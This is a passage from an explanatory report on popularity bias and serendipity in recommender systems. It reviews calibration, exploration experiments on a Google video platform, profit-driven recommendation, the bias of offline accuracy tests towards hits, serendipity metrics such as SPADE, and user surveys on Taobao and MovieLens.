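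The results are a good reason to check whether a system recommends popular items too much or too little before correcting it. They are weaker evidence that the hits on real services deserve more exposure. Schirmer and colleagues scored lists of 100 items, which have room for many more obscure titles than the ten or so a user is likely to look at. They also treated users' histories as a record of taste, although past recommendations helped shape those histories.

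Calibration also has limited power to reverse the loop. If 80 percent of everyone's past consumption went to hits, a perfectly calibrated system would still recommend hits 80 percent of the time. In the tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the personal adjustment left the average popularity of recommendations almost unchanged, with some users getting more obscure items and others more popular ones.

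### Do people choose the promoted items?

The one live test in Da Silva and Jannach's survey is Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, which compared calibrated and ordinary lists on a streaming service. According to Da Silva and Jannach, calibration promoted less popular titles without lowering the click rate on recommendations. The loss of accuracy that offline tests usually predict may therefore not matter much in practice, though a steady click rate doesn't show how far viewing spread. The test also showed that the effect of calibration depends heavily on the cutoff between popular and unpopular titles, because a badly placed cutoff can leave the lists almost unchanged.

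Smaller studies suggest that people will follow such lists. Da Silva and Jannach describe an online study with 500 participants in which calibration steered choices towards films that were less popular and had smaller budgets. Participants did not rate recommendation quality any lower, and they noticed the change only when they were told. In another study, 40 Spotify users added songs to their playlists from lists with different levels of popularity. The lists affected what they chose but not how satisfied they were, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of satisfaction.

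The Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* tried a simpler change on its website, replacing a list of the most popular articles with personalised, content-based recommendations. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that this reduced popularity bias over two weeks. It measured bias in what people read, which is a better measure than bias in what the site displayed. However, two major public events took place in those weeks. Such events draw readers to the same few articles whatever the site recommends, so reading may have spread out partly because the news died down.

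### Exploration on a Google video platform

Exploration directly addresses the lack of data, but it is hard to evaluate because the control group can benefit from what the test group discovers, as may have happened at Netflix.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users. The researchers, all from Google, ran their experiments on an unnamed short-video platform with billions of users, almost certainly YouTube Shorts. They randomly assigned users and videos to a test group or a control group, and showed users only the videos in their own group. All of a creator's videos went to the same group. The shares of users and videos had to match, for example 5 percent of each, because 5 percent of users exploring the entire catalogue would have given each video too little attention to make a difference.

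In the test group, the system reserved some places for new videos and tail videos (those with fewer than a set number of positive responses). It picked candidates similar to what each user had watched. The ordinary system filled the remaining places, and all the places in the control group.

Once a video had received enough positive responses, it lost access to the reserved places. The researchers then counted how many videos went on to pass various levels of success without that help, a number they call the discoverable corpus.

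| Positive responses after exploration ended | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|
| More than 100 in 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 in 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 in 3 months | +48% |
| More than 1 million in 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million in 3 months | +54% |

This is much stronger evidence than a count of recommended items, because people had to watch and respond to the videos. It also shows that the ordinary system had been missing videos that could become very popular.

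A market can gain successful videos without becoming more equal. Suppose the number of videos at every level of success grows by half while total viewing stays the same. Each video's share falls by a third, and so does the HHI. The Gini coefficient among those videos doesn't change, because their audiences are the same size relative to one another. Exploration seems to have given more videos a chance to become hits without making hits much less dominant over other videos.

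Su and colleagues found that the gap between the groups kept growing because creators in the test group were producing more videos that attracted an audience. A simulation with a fixed catalogue would miss this effect.

### What exploration costs

Su and colleagues acknowledge that recommending uncertain items often reduces engagement in the short term, but they give no figure for the loss caused by the reserved places. They estimated the long-term benefit to users in a separate four-week experiment that hid a random part of the catalogue from each user. The more videos they hid, the fewer satisfied daily users the platform had, and this decline grew over time. They inferred that letting users discover more videos would have the opposite effect.

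That inference is plausible but uncertain. Hiding random videos takes away established favourites, while exploration adds new videos to a catalogue that already has plenty of good ones. The researchers note that the benefit may level off as the corpus grows. Nobody measured the short-term loss and the long-term gain in the same experiment, so the net value of the reserved places is unknown.

A gentler form of exploration had no visible downside. The system ranked videos by scores drawn at random from each video's plausible range, rather than by their predicted scores. This method explores a video while its score is uncertain and mostly stops once there is enough data. For example, if the system predicts that 50 percent of viewers will finish video A, with a typical error of 2 percentage points, and 45 percent will finish video B, with a typical error of 10 points, B will rank above A about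 31 percent of the time, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. If more data confirm the 45 percent and reduce its error to 2 points, that falls to about 4 percent.

In a six-week test, this method increased positive responses to recently published videos by 1.2 to 2.6 percent, depending on the videos' age. The number of satisfied daily users also rose. In a separate test that divided both users and videos, the number of videos that passed 100 or 1,000 positive responses in a week rose by 5 to 6 percent. That increase is far smaller than with reserved places, but the researchers detected no loss to the company.

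### Does the change survive retraining?

The discoverable corpus shows that individual videos can keep an audience after their special treatment ends. But the test group kept receiving new videos through the reserved places, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the platform stopped exploring altogether. Later uploads might then face the same barrier as before.

Su and colleagues came closer to testing this by training one model on data from users whose recommendations included exploration, and another on data from users whose recommendations did not. They then used both models to serve recommendations without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploration data, and its advantage grew over three months.

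So the benefit of exploration survived retraining, at least while the system that collected the data kept exploring. But the researchers measured satisfaction and the model's uncertainty, not how viewing was spread across videos. A model with better data might recommend more tail videos, or just get better at choosing among popular ones. To find out whether the loop stays reversed, a platform would have to stop exploring, let the system retrain on its own results for several months, and track the tail's share of viewing.

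Exploration also makes the weighting of training data more reliable. When a system randomises some of its recommendations, engineers know the chance that each user would see each item and don't have to guess it from popularity. Randomisation also leaves fewer items with no chance of being shown.

### Withholding the biggest creators

A platform can also make room for smaller creators by removing some of the largest from its recommendations. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this from 8 to 15 January 2021 on a video platform that had more than 380 million daily users in 2023. They randomly chose 15 percent of the 0.3 percent of creators with the most followers. For a tenth of users, the platform removed those creators' videos from the recommendations. Another tenth served as the control group.

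The first group watched videos by creators who were about 26 percent less popular, measured by followers. The group spent 1.34 percent less time watching but uploaded 2.71 percent more videos. The researchers suggest two reasons, which the experiment could not separate. People who watch less have more time to make videos, and people who see less famous creators may think they have a better chance of finding an audience.

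Neither result is strong evidence about the long tail. The platform still recommended 85 percent of its biggest creators, and many of the replacements may have been nearly as famous. Some of the lost watch time may also be unrelated to popularity, since removing any creator the system had picked for a user is likely to leave that user with a worse match.

The experiment sampled 100,000 people who had both watched and uploaded at least one video in the previous 30 days. These users supplied about 90 percent of the platform's videos but accounted for only 30 percent of its viewing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people who only watch would react. If they watched less, they would not make up for it by uploading more.

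The extra videos did as well as other people's. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues found no detectable change in likes, comments or shares per video over the next two years, or in the creators' follower counts at the end of the experiment. But only a tenth of users had the new recommendations, so the extra uploads had little effect on competition for viewing time. If all users uploaded 2.71 percent more and watched 1.34 percent less, the average video would get about 4 percent less viewing time, and many of the videos added to the catalogue could end up in the unwatched part of the tail.

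### What platforms stand to gain or lose

Whether the trade is worthwhile for a platform depends on how much an upload is worth compared with a minute of viewing. Less viewing reduces advertising revenue immediately, while an extra video brings in value later, if at all. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model in which users divide their time between watching, creating and other leisure. It implied that for several groups of users, the platform would do best to recommend somewhat less popular creators than it did.

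Ordinary tests can discourage companies from this kind of exploration. A two-week experiment comparing two groups of users measures the watch time lost to exploration, but many of the benefits also reach the control group, and others appear only after the test ends. A company that approves only changes that immediately raise engagement would probably reject the reserved places, even if their benefits outweighed the lost watch time within a year.

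Some changes can widen what people consume without a trade-off. At Netflix, two months of general improvements both raised viewing and shifted it towards the middle tail. Commercial interest supports wider consumption less reliably when a platform earns more from some items than from others, because the platform then has a reason to favour those items whether or not they suit the customer.

*Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) studied this conflict on a telecommunications company's video-on-demand service. For half a year, the company randomly varied films' prices and on-screen positions for more than 600,000 households. Price increases deterred customers less when a film was in a prominent position on the left. The company could therefore gain by giving those positions to the films that brought in the most extra profit there,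 which were not always the films that would have benefited customers most.

The researchers used these results to simulate different recommender systems. With the most profitable one, consumer surplus was 8.44 percent lower than with the system that was best for customers, and the combined benefit to customers and the company was 2.07 percent below its maximum. For some sets of films, these losses reached 28.7 and 12.2 percent. Yet several systems in common use were no better for customers than the most profitable one.

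A company that pursues profit can help or hurt the tail. Suppose it could use a prominent place to sell either 40 copies of a hit at a profit of $1 each or 15 copies of an obscure film at a profit of $3 each. The obscure film would earn $45 and the hit $40, so the company would promote the obscure film. If the profit on the obscure film were $2 a copy, it would earn $30 and the company would promote the hit.

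Customers' reactions limit how far a company can take this. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, customers became less tolerant of higher prices in the prominent places as the test went on. The researchers think people learned that a prominent place didn't guarantee a good film.

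## How is serendipity measured, and does it reward reaching the tail?

The usual offline test of a recommender system hides some of a user's past choices and checks whether the system recommends them. This measures accuracy but also favours popular items, so researchers have proposed separate scores for novelty, unexpectedness and serendipity. Only some of these reward reaching the long tail, and a system can do well on several of them with recommendations that nobody wants.

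### Why offline tests favour hits

Suppose 200 people would enjoy a certain hit film, and 200 would enjoy a certain obscure one. Of those who would enjoy the hit, 160 have already watched it, but only ten of those who would enjoy the obscure film have watched it. A test that hides a fifth of these viewing records hides 32 views of the hit and two of the obscure film. A system that recommends the hit to everyone can therefore get up to 32 correct answers, while one that recommends the obscure film to everyone can get at most two. Yet 190 people who would enjoy the obscure film haven't seen it, compared with only 40 for the hit.

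Accuracy tests favour popular items, because the items with the most training data also have the most test data. *Recommender Systems* (2023) calls this "a clear self-fulfilling prophecy". Training on older records and testing on newer ones doesn't remove the bias, since popular items tend to stay popular. Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015) found that some algorithms with good accuracy scores recommended only a tiny fraction of the catalogue, or mostly top sellers.

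The test also treats every item without a record as a wrong answer, whether the user disliked it or never came across it. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian and Ekstrand, 2020) showed in a simulation that missing data can make a popularity list look more accurate than a perfect personalised recommender. The test penalises the most novel recommendations most, because an item the user has never heard of can't be among their past choices.

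In *Should I Follow the Crowd?*, Cañamares and Castells (2018) examined how far such a test can mislead by collecting data without the usual gaps. They drew about 1,000 tracks at random from the streaming service Deezer and randomly assigned about 100 of them to each of some 1,000 people. Everyone had to play their tracks and report whether they liked each one and whether they had heard it before.

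The researchers then imitated ordinary data by keeping only the answers about tracks that people already knew. On this data, recommending the most popular tracks looked clearly better than recommending random ones. When they used all the answers, the popular tracks did slightly worse than the random ones. One likely reason is that many people who would enjoy a popular track have already found it, so the system can only recommend it to everyone else.

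Popularity is sometimes a better guide. When Cañamares and Castells rearranged the data so that discovery didn't depend on taste, popular tracks beat random ones, though the ordinary test greatly exaggerated their advantage. Ranking tracks by the share of their listeners who liked them often worked better than ranking by the number who did.

Few datasets allow this kind of check. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) uses three that do, because they include tests in which users saw random items or responded to every item in a set. With ordinary data, researchers can give less credit for correctly predicting a popular item. *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric* (Kasalický, Alves and Kordík, 2023) found that doing this while also accounting for when transactions took place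 made offline tests better at picking the model that would do best on a live service. The adjustment is therefore useful even to a company with no interest in the tail.

A newer idea is to have a language model fill in the missing judgements. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, Otero and Parapar (2026) used Llama 4 Scout to summarise the tastes of 500 MovieLens users and then judge recommended films they had never rated. They ranked 31 versions of recommendation algorithms by accuracy and by the average popularity of what they recommended. When they gave the model both the summary and the user's past ratings, the correlation between the two rankings fell by about 0.2, which means the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order fell by about 10 percentage points.

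The same method did not help on a dataset of 10,000 well-known books. It strengthened the link with popularity on one accuracy measure and made little difference on the other. Because the catalogue had no obscure books, the new judgements could only add evidence for popular ones. The language model may also favour famous films, so its judgements are an imperfect substitute for users' own.

No single test design has solved the problem. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) compared several designs against much more complete user feedback and found that the best one depended on the dataset and on what the researchers wanted to predict.

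### From bananas to serendipity

Even a perfect measure of accuracy would leave out part of what makes a recommendation useful. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a grocery shop that suggests bananas to everyone who hasn't picked any up. The suggestion is accurate because almost everyone buys bananas, but shoppers already know whether they want some. Most music fans have already decided whether to buy the Beatles' *White Album*, so a much better recommendation is an obscure garage band that a customer would love but wouldn't otherwise hear about.

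Three terms describe what the bananas lack and what they have:

- Relevance means that the user likes the item or finds it useful.
- Novelty means that the user didn't know about it.
- Unexpectedness means that the user would not have anticipated the recommendation, given their habits or what is generally popular.

Oku (2026), in *RecField*, defines a serendipitous recommendation as one that is relevant, novel and unexpected, a definition taken from earlier research on MovieLens. A recommendation for bananas, for example, is relevant but neither novel nor unexpected. Herlocker and colleagues use film directors to separate novelty from serendipity. A film by someone's favourite director can be new to them, but they would probably have found it anyway. A good film by a director they have never tried is more likely to be serendipitous.

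Herlocker and colleagues suggested dividing the chance that a user will like an item by the chance that an average person will. If a user has a 60 percent chance of liking the *White Album* and the average is 50 percent, the ratio is 1.2. If the same user has a 10 percent chance of liking the garage band and the average is 1 percent, the ratio is 10, so the band ranks first. This resembles the bookshop's comparison with chance and has the same weakness when there is little data about the rare item.

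The ratio is a way to choose recommendations, but it doesn't measure whether they succeeded. Herlocker and colleagues thought a good measure would track whether customers, over time, bought kinds of things they had never bought before and were happy with them. They described the usual accuracy tests as "directly antithetical to serendipity" and left designing a better measure as an open problem.

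Later researchers looked for a score that they could calculate from a single list. Murakami, Mori and Orihara, in *Metrics for evaluation of Serendipity of recommendation list*, proposed comparing a system's output with that of a primitive prediction method, which stands for what anyone would expect. Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach (2010), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built on this idea. They remove everything the primitive method would also have recommended, and score what is left:

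serendipity = (unexpected recommendations that are useful) ÷ (all unexpected recommendations)

Ge and colleagues wanted users to judge whether a recommendation was useful. They proposed playing people songs without titles or artists' names and asking whether they knew and liked each one. In offline tests, researchers usually count an item as useful if it is among the user's choices that were hidden from the recommender, which brings back the bias towards popular items.

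### Three scores for the same list

Suppose a system recommends five films to someone who mostly watches crime films.

| Film | Users who know it | Novelty | Distance from history | User likes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime hit | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 0.1 | Yes |
| Musical hit | 1 in 4 | 2 bits | 0.9 | Yes |
| Obscure crime film | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.1 | Yes |
| Obscure documentary | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits | 0.8 | Yes |
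| Obscure cartoon | 1 in 4,096 | 12 bits | 1.0 | No |

The usual novelty score, which researchers often trace to Vargas and Castells, in *Rank and Relevance in Novelty and Diversity Metrics for Recommender Systems*, depends on the share of users, *p*, who know an item:

novelty = −log₂ *p*

Each halving of the audience adds one bit. A film known to half of all users scores 1 bit, and one known to one user in a thousand scores about 10. The average for this list is 7 bits. Services seldom know what people have heard of, so researchers estimate *p* from how many users have seen, rated or consumed the item. Despite its name, the score therefore measures reach into the tail. As *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) points out, it measures how rare an item is across the whole dataset, not whether it is unfamiliar to a particular user.

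A distance score compares each film with the user's own history:

distance = 1 − (average similarity to the films in the user's history)

If the documentary has a similarity of 0.3 to one film in the history and 0.1 to another, its average similarity is 0.2 and its distance is 0.8. *Understand your Users, An Ensemble Learning Framework for Natural Noise Filtering* (Hawat, Al Jurdi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a distance of this kind by relevance to get a serendipity score. If relevance is 1 for a film the user likes and 0 for one they don't, the five films score 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0, for an average of 0.38. The musical hit scores highest, although a quarter of all users know it.

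In the score by Ge and colleagues, which films count as unexpected depends on the primitive method. If that method is a popularity list that contains the two hits, the three obscure films are unexpected. The user likes two of them, the crime film and the documentary, so the score is two-thirds. If the method recommends films similar to the user's history, it would have picked the two crime films, so the musical, the documentary and the cartoon are unexpected. The user likes the musical and the documentary, so the score is again two-thirds, even though the hit musical now counts instead of the obscure crime film.

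### Where serendipity and the tail come apart

Serendipity and tail reach are different goals. A hit musical could surprise someone who never watches musicals, but recommending it does not reach the tail. Recommending an obscure crime film does, but the film may be just what the user would expect. Ge and colleagues make the same distinction with an action fan, for whom an unknown action film is novel and an enjoyable documentary is serendipitous.

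They nevertheless argue that more serendipity leads to wider coverage of the catalogue, because a system has to recommend rarely rated items to be serendipitous, but serendipity can rise without wider coverage. Suppose a service has 100 crime fans and 100 fans of musicals, and recommends the most popular crime film to the first group and the most popular musical to the second. Everyone likes their recommendation, but its distance from their history is only 0.1. The service then swaps the two films. The distance rises to 0.9, and half the people in each group enjoy the unfamiliar film. Serendipity, measured as the average of distance times relevance, rises from 0.1 to 0.45, but the service still recommends the same two hits to 100 people each.

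Using a popularity list as the primitive method rules out the biggest hits but doesn't require a system to recommend much less popular titles. If the list contains the ten most popular titles, the eleventh counts as unexpected. In a catalogue of 7,000 titles like Netflix's, a system could fill its recommendations with titles ranked 11 to 50, which are all superstars by the 5 percent cut-off that Netflix's researchers used. The serendipity score in the *Offline A/B Testing* paper similarly favours items just below the top over the most obscure ones, because an item contributes to the score only if it has many interactions but not too many.

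Other scores mix the two goals. *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes one that adds up relevance, diversity, difference from the user's history and unpopularity, each with its own weight. If we leave out diversity and define unpopularity as the share of users who don't know a film, unpopularity is 0.75 for the musical hit and 0.999 for the obscure crime film. Both films are equally relevant. With equal weights on difference and unpopularity, the musical scores 1.65 and the crime film 1.10. If unpopularity counts four times as much, the crime film scores 4.10 and the musical 3.90. Readers can therefore learn little about the tail from a claim that an algorithm "improves serendipity" unless the researchers also report the formula and its weights.

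### Scoring well with bad recommendations

Novelty scores are the easiest to exploit. Most items in a large catalogue are obscure, so a system that picks at random has a high average novelty. In the list of five films, the cartoon that the user dislikes has the highest novelty. A system can also raise the score by recommending obscure crime films to crime fans, without surprising them. Distance has the opposite weakness, since any film unlike the user's history raises it, whether the film is obscure or a worldwide hit.

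Random recommendations did well on these scores in tests reported in *SPADE* (Vente, Peirsman and colleagues, 2026). On MIND, a news-reading dataset, *SPADE* compared random articles with recommendations from EASE, a collaborative filtering algorithm that learns how strongly each item predicts every other item.

| Score on MIND | EASE | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (NDCG) | 0.529 | 0.0006 |
| Difference from a popularity list | 5.28 | 5.50 |
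| Distance from the user's history | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Novelty | 1.74 | Infinite |

NDCG is an accuracy score, with a maximum of 1, that gives more credit for correct items near the top of the list. The infinite novelty presumably comes from articles that had no readers in the training data.

Requiring relevance stops a purely random system from scoring well, but other loopholes remain. The score by Ge and colleagues divides the number of unexpected items the user likes by the total number of unexpected items, so a system can score well while recommending very few of them. A list of nine bestsellers and one unexpected film that the user likes scores 100 percent, while a list of ten unexpected films, six of which the user likes, scores only 60 percent.

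If relevance is judged from past records, a system built to score well on distance should recommend hits from unfamiliar genres. They count as surprising because they differ from the user's history, and they are more likely than obscure films to be among the hidden choices.

### SPADE: distance from the obvious

Vente and colleagues designed SPADE (Serendipitous Pareto Distance Evaluation) to close these gaps. It gives credit only for correct recommendations, and only to the extent that they are both less popular and less similar to the user's history than the obvious choices.

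The method places every item on a graph for each user. The horizontal axis is popularity, which is the item's number of users divided by that of the most popular item. The vertical axis is similarity to the user's history. For each item *i* and each item *j* in the history, the similarity is

max{0, log[(*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) ÷ (*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ/*n* + 1)]}

*n*ᵢⱼ is the number of users the two items share, *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ are the numbers of users each item has, and *n* is the total number of users. As in the bookshop example, the formula compares the actual number of shared users with the number expected by chance, but it adds 1 to each to make the results more stable for rare items. SPADE sums these values over the user's history and rescales the totals to between 0 and 1.

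An item is on the frontier if no other item is both more popular and more similar to the user's history. The frontier runs from the most popular item to the most similar one and includes the best compromises between them. The SPADE score of a correct recommendation is its straight-line distance from the nearest item on the frontier. Incorrect recommendations score zero.

In this example, a customer of the earlier bookshop has bought only the gardening book, which 400 of the shop's 10,000 customers have bought. The bestseller is the shop's most popular book, the fern book is the most similar to the gardening book, and these two form the frontier.

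| Book | Buyers | Shared with gardening book | Popularity | Similarity | SPADE score if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestseller | 2,000 | 120 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Fern book | 4 | 2 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cookbook | 800 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| History of tea | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

Under SPADE, the fern book scores zero even though it is by far the most obscure, because it is so close to a gardener's habits that they might well expect it. The most popular item in a catalogue also scores zero for everyone, even people who have never tried anything like it. Among the five films above, the documentary would be the clearest success.

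SPADE rewards avoiding hits more than reaching deep into the tail. It measures an item's popularity as a fraction of the top item's audience, so items with 5 percent and 0.5 percent of that audience are only 0.045 apart on the horizontal axis. The novelty score would separate them by 3.3 bits. A system can therefore score almost as high on SPADE by recommending moderately popular items as by recommending very obscure ones.

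The position of the frontier also depends on the similarity measure. Vente and colleagues chose one that tends to give rare items higher values. With cosine similarity, popular items would also tend to be the most similar, and the frontier could shrink to almost a single point. The same recommendations could therefore get different scores under other reasonable measures.

### What the SPADE tests found

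Vente and colleagues tested SPADE on research papers (CiteULike), news (MIND) and three sets of film ratings, two from MovieLens and one from Netflix. They compared EASE with SLIM, a similar algorithm, an item-based method (ItemKNN), a popularity list and random recommendations. These were the results for lists of ten items on two of the datasets:

| | Netflix: accuracy | Netflix: SPADE | CiteULike: accuracy | CiteULike: SPADE |
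|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 0.316 | 0.127 | 0.277 | 0.406 |
| SLIM | 0.281 | 0.117 | 0.194 | 0.341 |
| ItemKNN | 0.190 | 0.061 | 0.240 | 0.403 |
| Popularity list | 0.110 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Random recommendations and popularity lists had the lowest SPADE scores on all five datasets, as the researchers had intended. But SPADE ranked the five algorithms in the same order as accuracy did on every dataset, so the new score would not have led anyone to choose a different algorithm in these tests. On CiteULike, where ItemKNN overtook SLIM in accuracy, it also overtook SLIM on SPADE.

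SPADE's averaging probably explains much of this. The very low scores for random recommendations suggest that a user with no correct recommendations counts as zero. Suppose one system finds a correct item for 80 of 100 users, at an average distance of 0.2 from the frontier, and another finds one for 30 users, at an average distance of 0.5. The first scores 0.16 and the second 0.15, although the second system's successes are much more surprising. Reporting the share of users with a correct item and the average distance for those users separately would show the difference.

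Vente and colleagues also describe two users whose hidden choices included an unusual film. One mostly watched drama, crime and thrillers but had watched *Retroactive*, a 1997 science fiction film with an audience 0.5 percent as large as the most popular film's. The other preferred action and adventure but had watched *The Way of the Gun*, a 2000 crime film with an audience 5 percent as large. A system would have scored highly for recommending either film to the user who had watched it.

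The records don't show whether these films were pleasant surprises. Science fiction already made up 9 percent of the first user's history, and crime 11.6 percent of the second's, so neither genre was new to them. Someone may also watch an unusual film because a friend chose it. Hawat and colleagues warn that an odd item in a person's history can be either a serendipitous find or noise that has little to do with their tastes. SPADE scores these odd items highest, so noise could have a large effect on its results.

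SPADE also has the limits of other offline tests. It counts as correct only items that users found without the system under test, whereas Herlocker and colleagues defined a serendipitous item as one the user might not otherwise have discovered. An excellent suggestion that a user never came across therefore counts as a mistake. The researchers also removed items with fewer than five interactions, so the tests left out the most obscure part of the tail.

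Vente and colleagues did not ask users whether the high-scoring recommendations surprised or pleased them. There is reason to doubt that such scores match people's experience, since *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison of other serendipity formulas with users' own answers found mostly weak correlations.

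## Do serendipitous recommendations please users and change what they consume?

Serendipity formulas matched people's experience poorly in a study on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping app. *User Validation of Recommendation Serendipity Metrics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 formulas with the answers of 11,429 shoppers. Between December 2017 and March 2018, each shopper saw one recommended product and rated it out of five on several statements, including whether it was unexpected, novel and "a pleasant surprise". Chinese has an everyday word for a pleasant surprise, so the researchers could ask about serendipity directly.

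### Do the formulas match what shoppers feel?

A correlation of 1 would mean that a formula put recommendations in the same order as shoppers did, and 0 would mean no relation. These are the results for three of the formulas:

| Formula | Unexpected | Novel | Pleasant surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the user's history, by product category | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Average distance from the user's history, by shared users | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
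| Novelty score, based on how few users clicked the product | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The formulas weakly predicted unexpectedness and barely predicted pleasant surprise. Of the 22 formulas, 21 correlated negatively with pleasant surprise. *The Serendiptionnaire* describes these correlations as largely non-significant, but the original paper marks significance only for positive ones. With more than 11,000 people, chance would rarely produce a correlation beyond 0.02 in either direction, so 15 of the negative correlations are probably real, though tiny.

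Only the third formula gives higher scores to long-tail products. Shoppers did not find products with few clicks more novel than products with many. However, Chen and colleagues estimated popularity from three months of clicks by only some of Taobao's users, so they may have misjudged which products were obscure.

Some formulas did much better when the researchers multiplied distance by relevance, with correlations of up to 0.62. But the relevance figure was the same shopper's answer to whether the product matched their interests, which an offline test wouldn't have. The 0.62 came from the formula in the second row, which did badly on its own. It averages the recommended product's distance from everything a shopper had clicked, about 1,500 products for a typical person. Most of those would share few users with the recommended product, so the average distance was probably close to 1 for nearly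 everyone, and multiplying by it would barely change the relevance rating. If so, the result mainly shows that people who call a product relevant also tend to call it a pleasant surprise.

The survey also tested four algorithms, assigned to shoppers at random. One recommended the most-clicked product to everyone, and shoppers rated that product the most unexpected and the least pleasant surprise. Many serendipity formulas, including SPADE, treat the most popular product as the obvious choice. But in a shop that sells everything from toys to air conditioners, that product may have nothing to do with what a particular person wants, so it can easily be unexpected.

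### What makes a surprise pleasant?

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, analysed 2,348 responses, apparently from the first three weeks of the same survey. They fitted a path model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how some answers predict others. A weight of 0.3 means people who scored one standard deviation higher on the first answer averaged 0.3 standard deviations higher on the second, if their other answers in the model were the same.

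Perceived serendipity had a weight of 0.31 on satisfaction. The other answers could predict satisfaction directly, through serendipity, or both. The last column below shows each answer's total weight, which is the product of the weights along each route, added across all routes.

| | Weight on serendipity | Direct weight on satisfaction | Total on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
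| Relevant | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Novel | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Unexpected | 0.23 | – | 0.07 |

Novelty and unexpectedness were associated with higher satisfaction, and serendipity partly or wholly explained the association. But relevance mattered about five times as much as unexpectedness, and timing mattered slightly more than relevance. For example, a camera that suits a keen photographer may still be a poor recommendation the week after they bought one.

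The model can't establish that serendipity caused the satisfaction. Each person answered every question in one sitting, so someone in a good mood may have given higher ratings throughout. The serendipity question was also about a *pleasant* surprise, so some of its link with satisfaction arises because both questions measure pleasure. The survey measured whether people said they would buy the product, not whether they did.

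The random assignment of algorithms gives firmer evidence. A version of collaborative filtering designed for serendipity left shoppers more satisfied and more inclined to buy than the other three algorithms did. However, shoppers also rated its suggestions the most relevant and the most timely, and no more unexpected than those from the versions designed for relevance or novelty. Better matching alone could therefore explain the higher satisfaction and intention to buy.

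### Eight kinds of serendipity on MovieLens

An earlier survey, by Denis Kotkov and colleagues in 2018, asked 475 MovieLens users about particular films. The researchers distinguished two kinds of novelty: the user first heard of the film from MovieLens, or MovieLens influenced their decision to watch it. They also distinguished four kinds of unexpectedness:

- The user had not expected to enjoy the film.
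- The user would not normally have discovered it alone.
- The film differed from what the user usually watched.
- The user was surprised that MovieLens picked it.

Chen and colleagues examined eight definitions of serendipity, one for each pairing of a kind of novelty with a kind of unexpectedness. They report that serendipity under most of these definitions was associated with users saying that a film had broadened their preferences, but that it did not affect satisfaction under any of them.

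This result differs from the Taobao survey's, but the two surveys measured different things. Kotkov's definitions combine novelty with unexpectedness and don't include whether the surprise was pleasant. Also, the Taobao shoppers were judging a picture, a short description and a price, while the MovieLens users answered questions about films they had watched. Together, the surveys suggest that a surprise has to be welcome to raise satisfaction, and that people can feel a film has widened their taste without being more satisfied with it.

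Only one of the four kinds of unexpectedness is about films that are hard to discover, and even that depends on the person.

Oku adapted Kotkov's questions for an experiment with 57 people. Participants arranged films into groups on a screen and marked any that caught their interest as favourites. A random half also saw lists of related films, such as others by the same director. Afterwards, participants rated up to five of their favourites.

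Participants who received recommendations reported a stronger wish to watch their favourites (4.0 versus 3.6 out of 5) and said more often that the films had broadened their preferences (3.2 versus 2.6). Their ratings for novelty and unexpectedness were not significantly higher. Only 15 of the 108 films they rated came directly from the recommendation lists, and the differences were about as large for the other 93. Oku suggests that the lists prompted people to search for related films and reconsider ones they already knew.

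If that is right, counting clicks on recommendations misses part of their effect. But each person rated several films, and the statistical tests treated every film as a separate observation, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The experiment also used a catalogue of popular films and did not follow what people watched later, so it doesn't show that anyone went on to watch a wider range of films or any from the long tail.

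### The Serendiptionnaire

Researchers have used so many different questions about serendipity that their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, Brett Binst and Annelien Smets of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel proposed a common questionnaire, *The Serendiptionnaire*. It defines serendipity as a fortuitous encounter with content that is refreshing and enriching, a definition taken from their interview study with Lien Michiels, *What Is Serendipity?* (2025).

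Each part of the definition covers several possibilities. An encounter can be fortuitous because the user wasn't looking for the item, didn't expect it, would have struggled to find it, or saw something in a new light. Content can be refreshing because it is new, unlike the user's normal choices, or a reminder of something they once liked. It can be enriching because it is useful, moving or inspiring, among other reasons. Different combinations describe different varieties of serendipity, and most of them have no necessary connection with the long tail:

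| Variety | What the user experiences | Must the item be obscure? |
|---|---|---|
| Taste-broadening | Interest in something unlike their normal choices | No, a crime fan could discover a hit musical |
| Taste-deepening | A new side to a familiar kind of content | No, it could be a famous song they already like |
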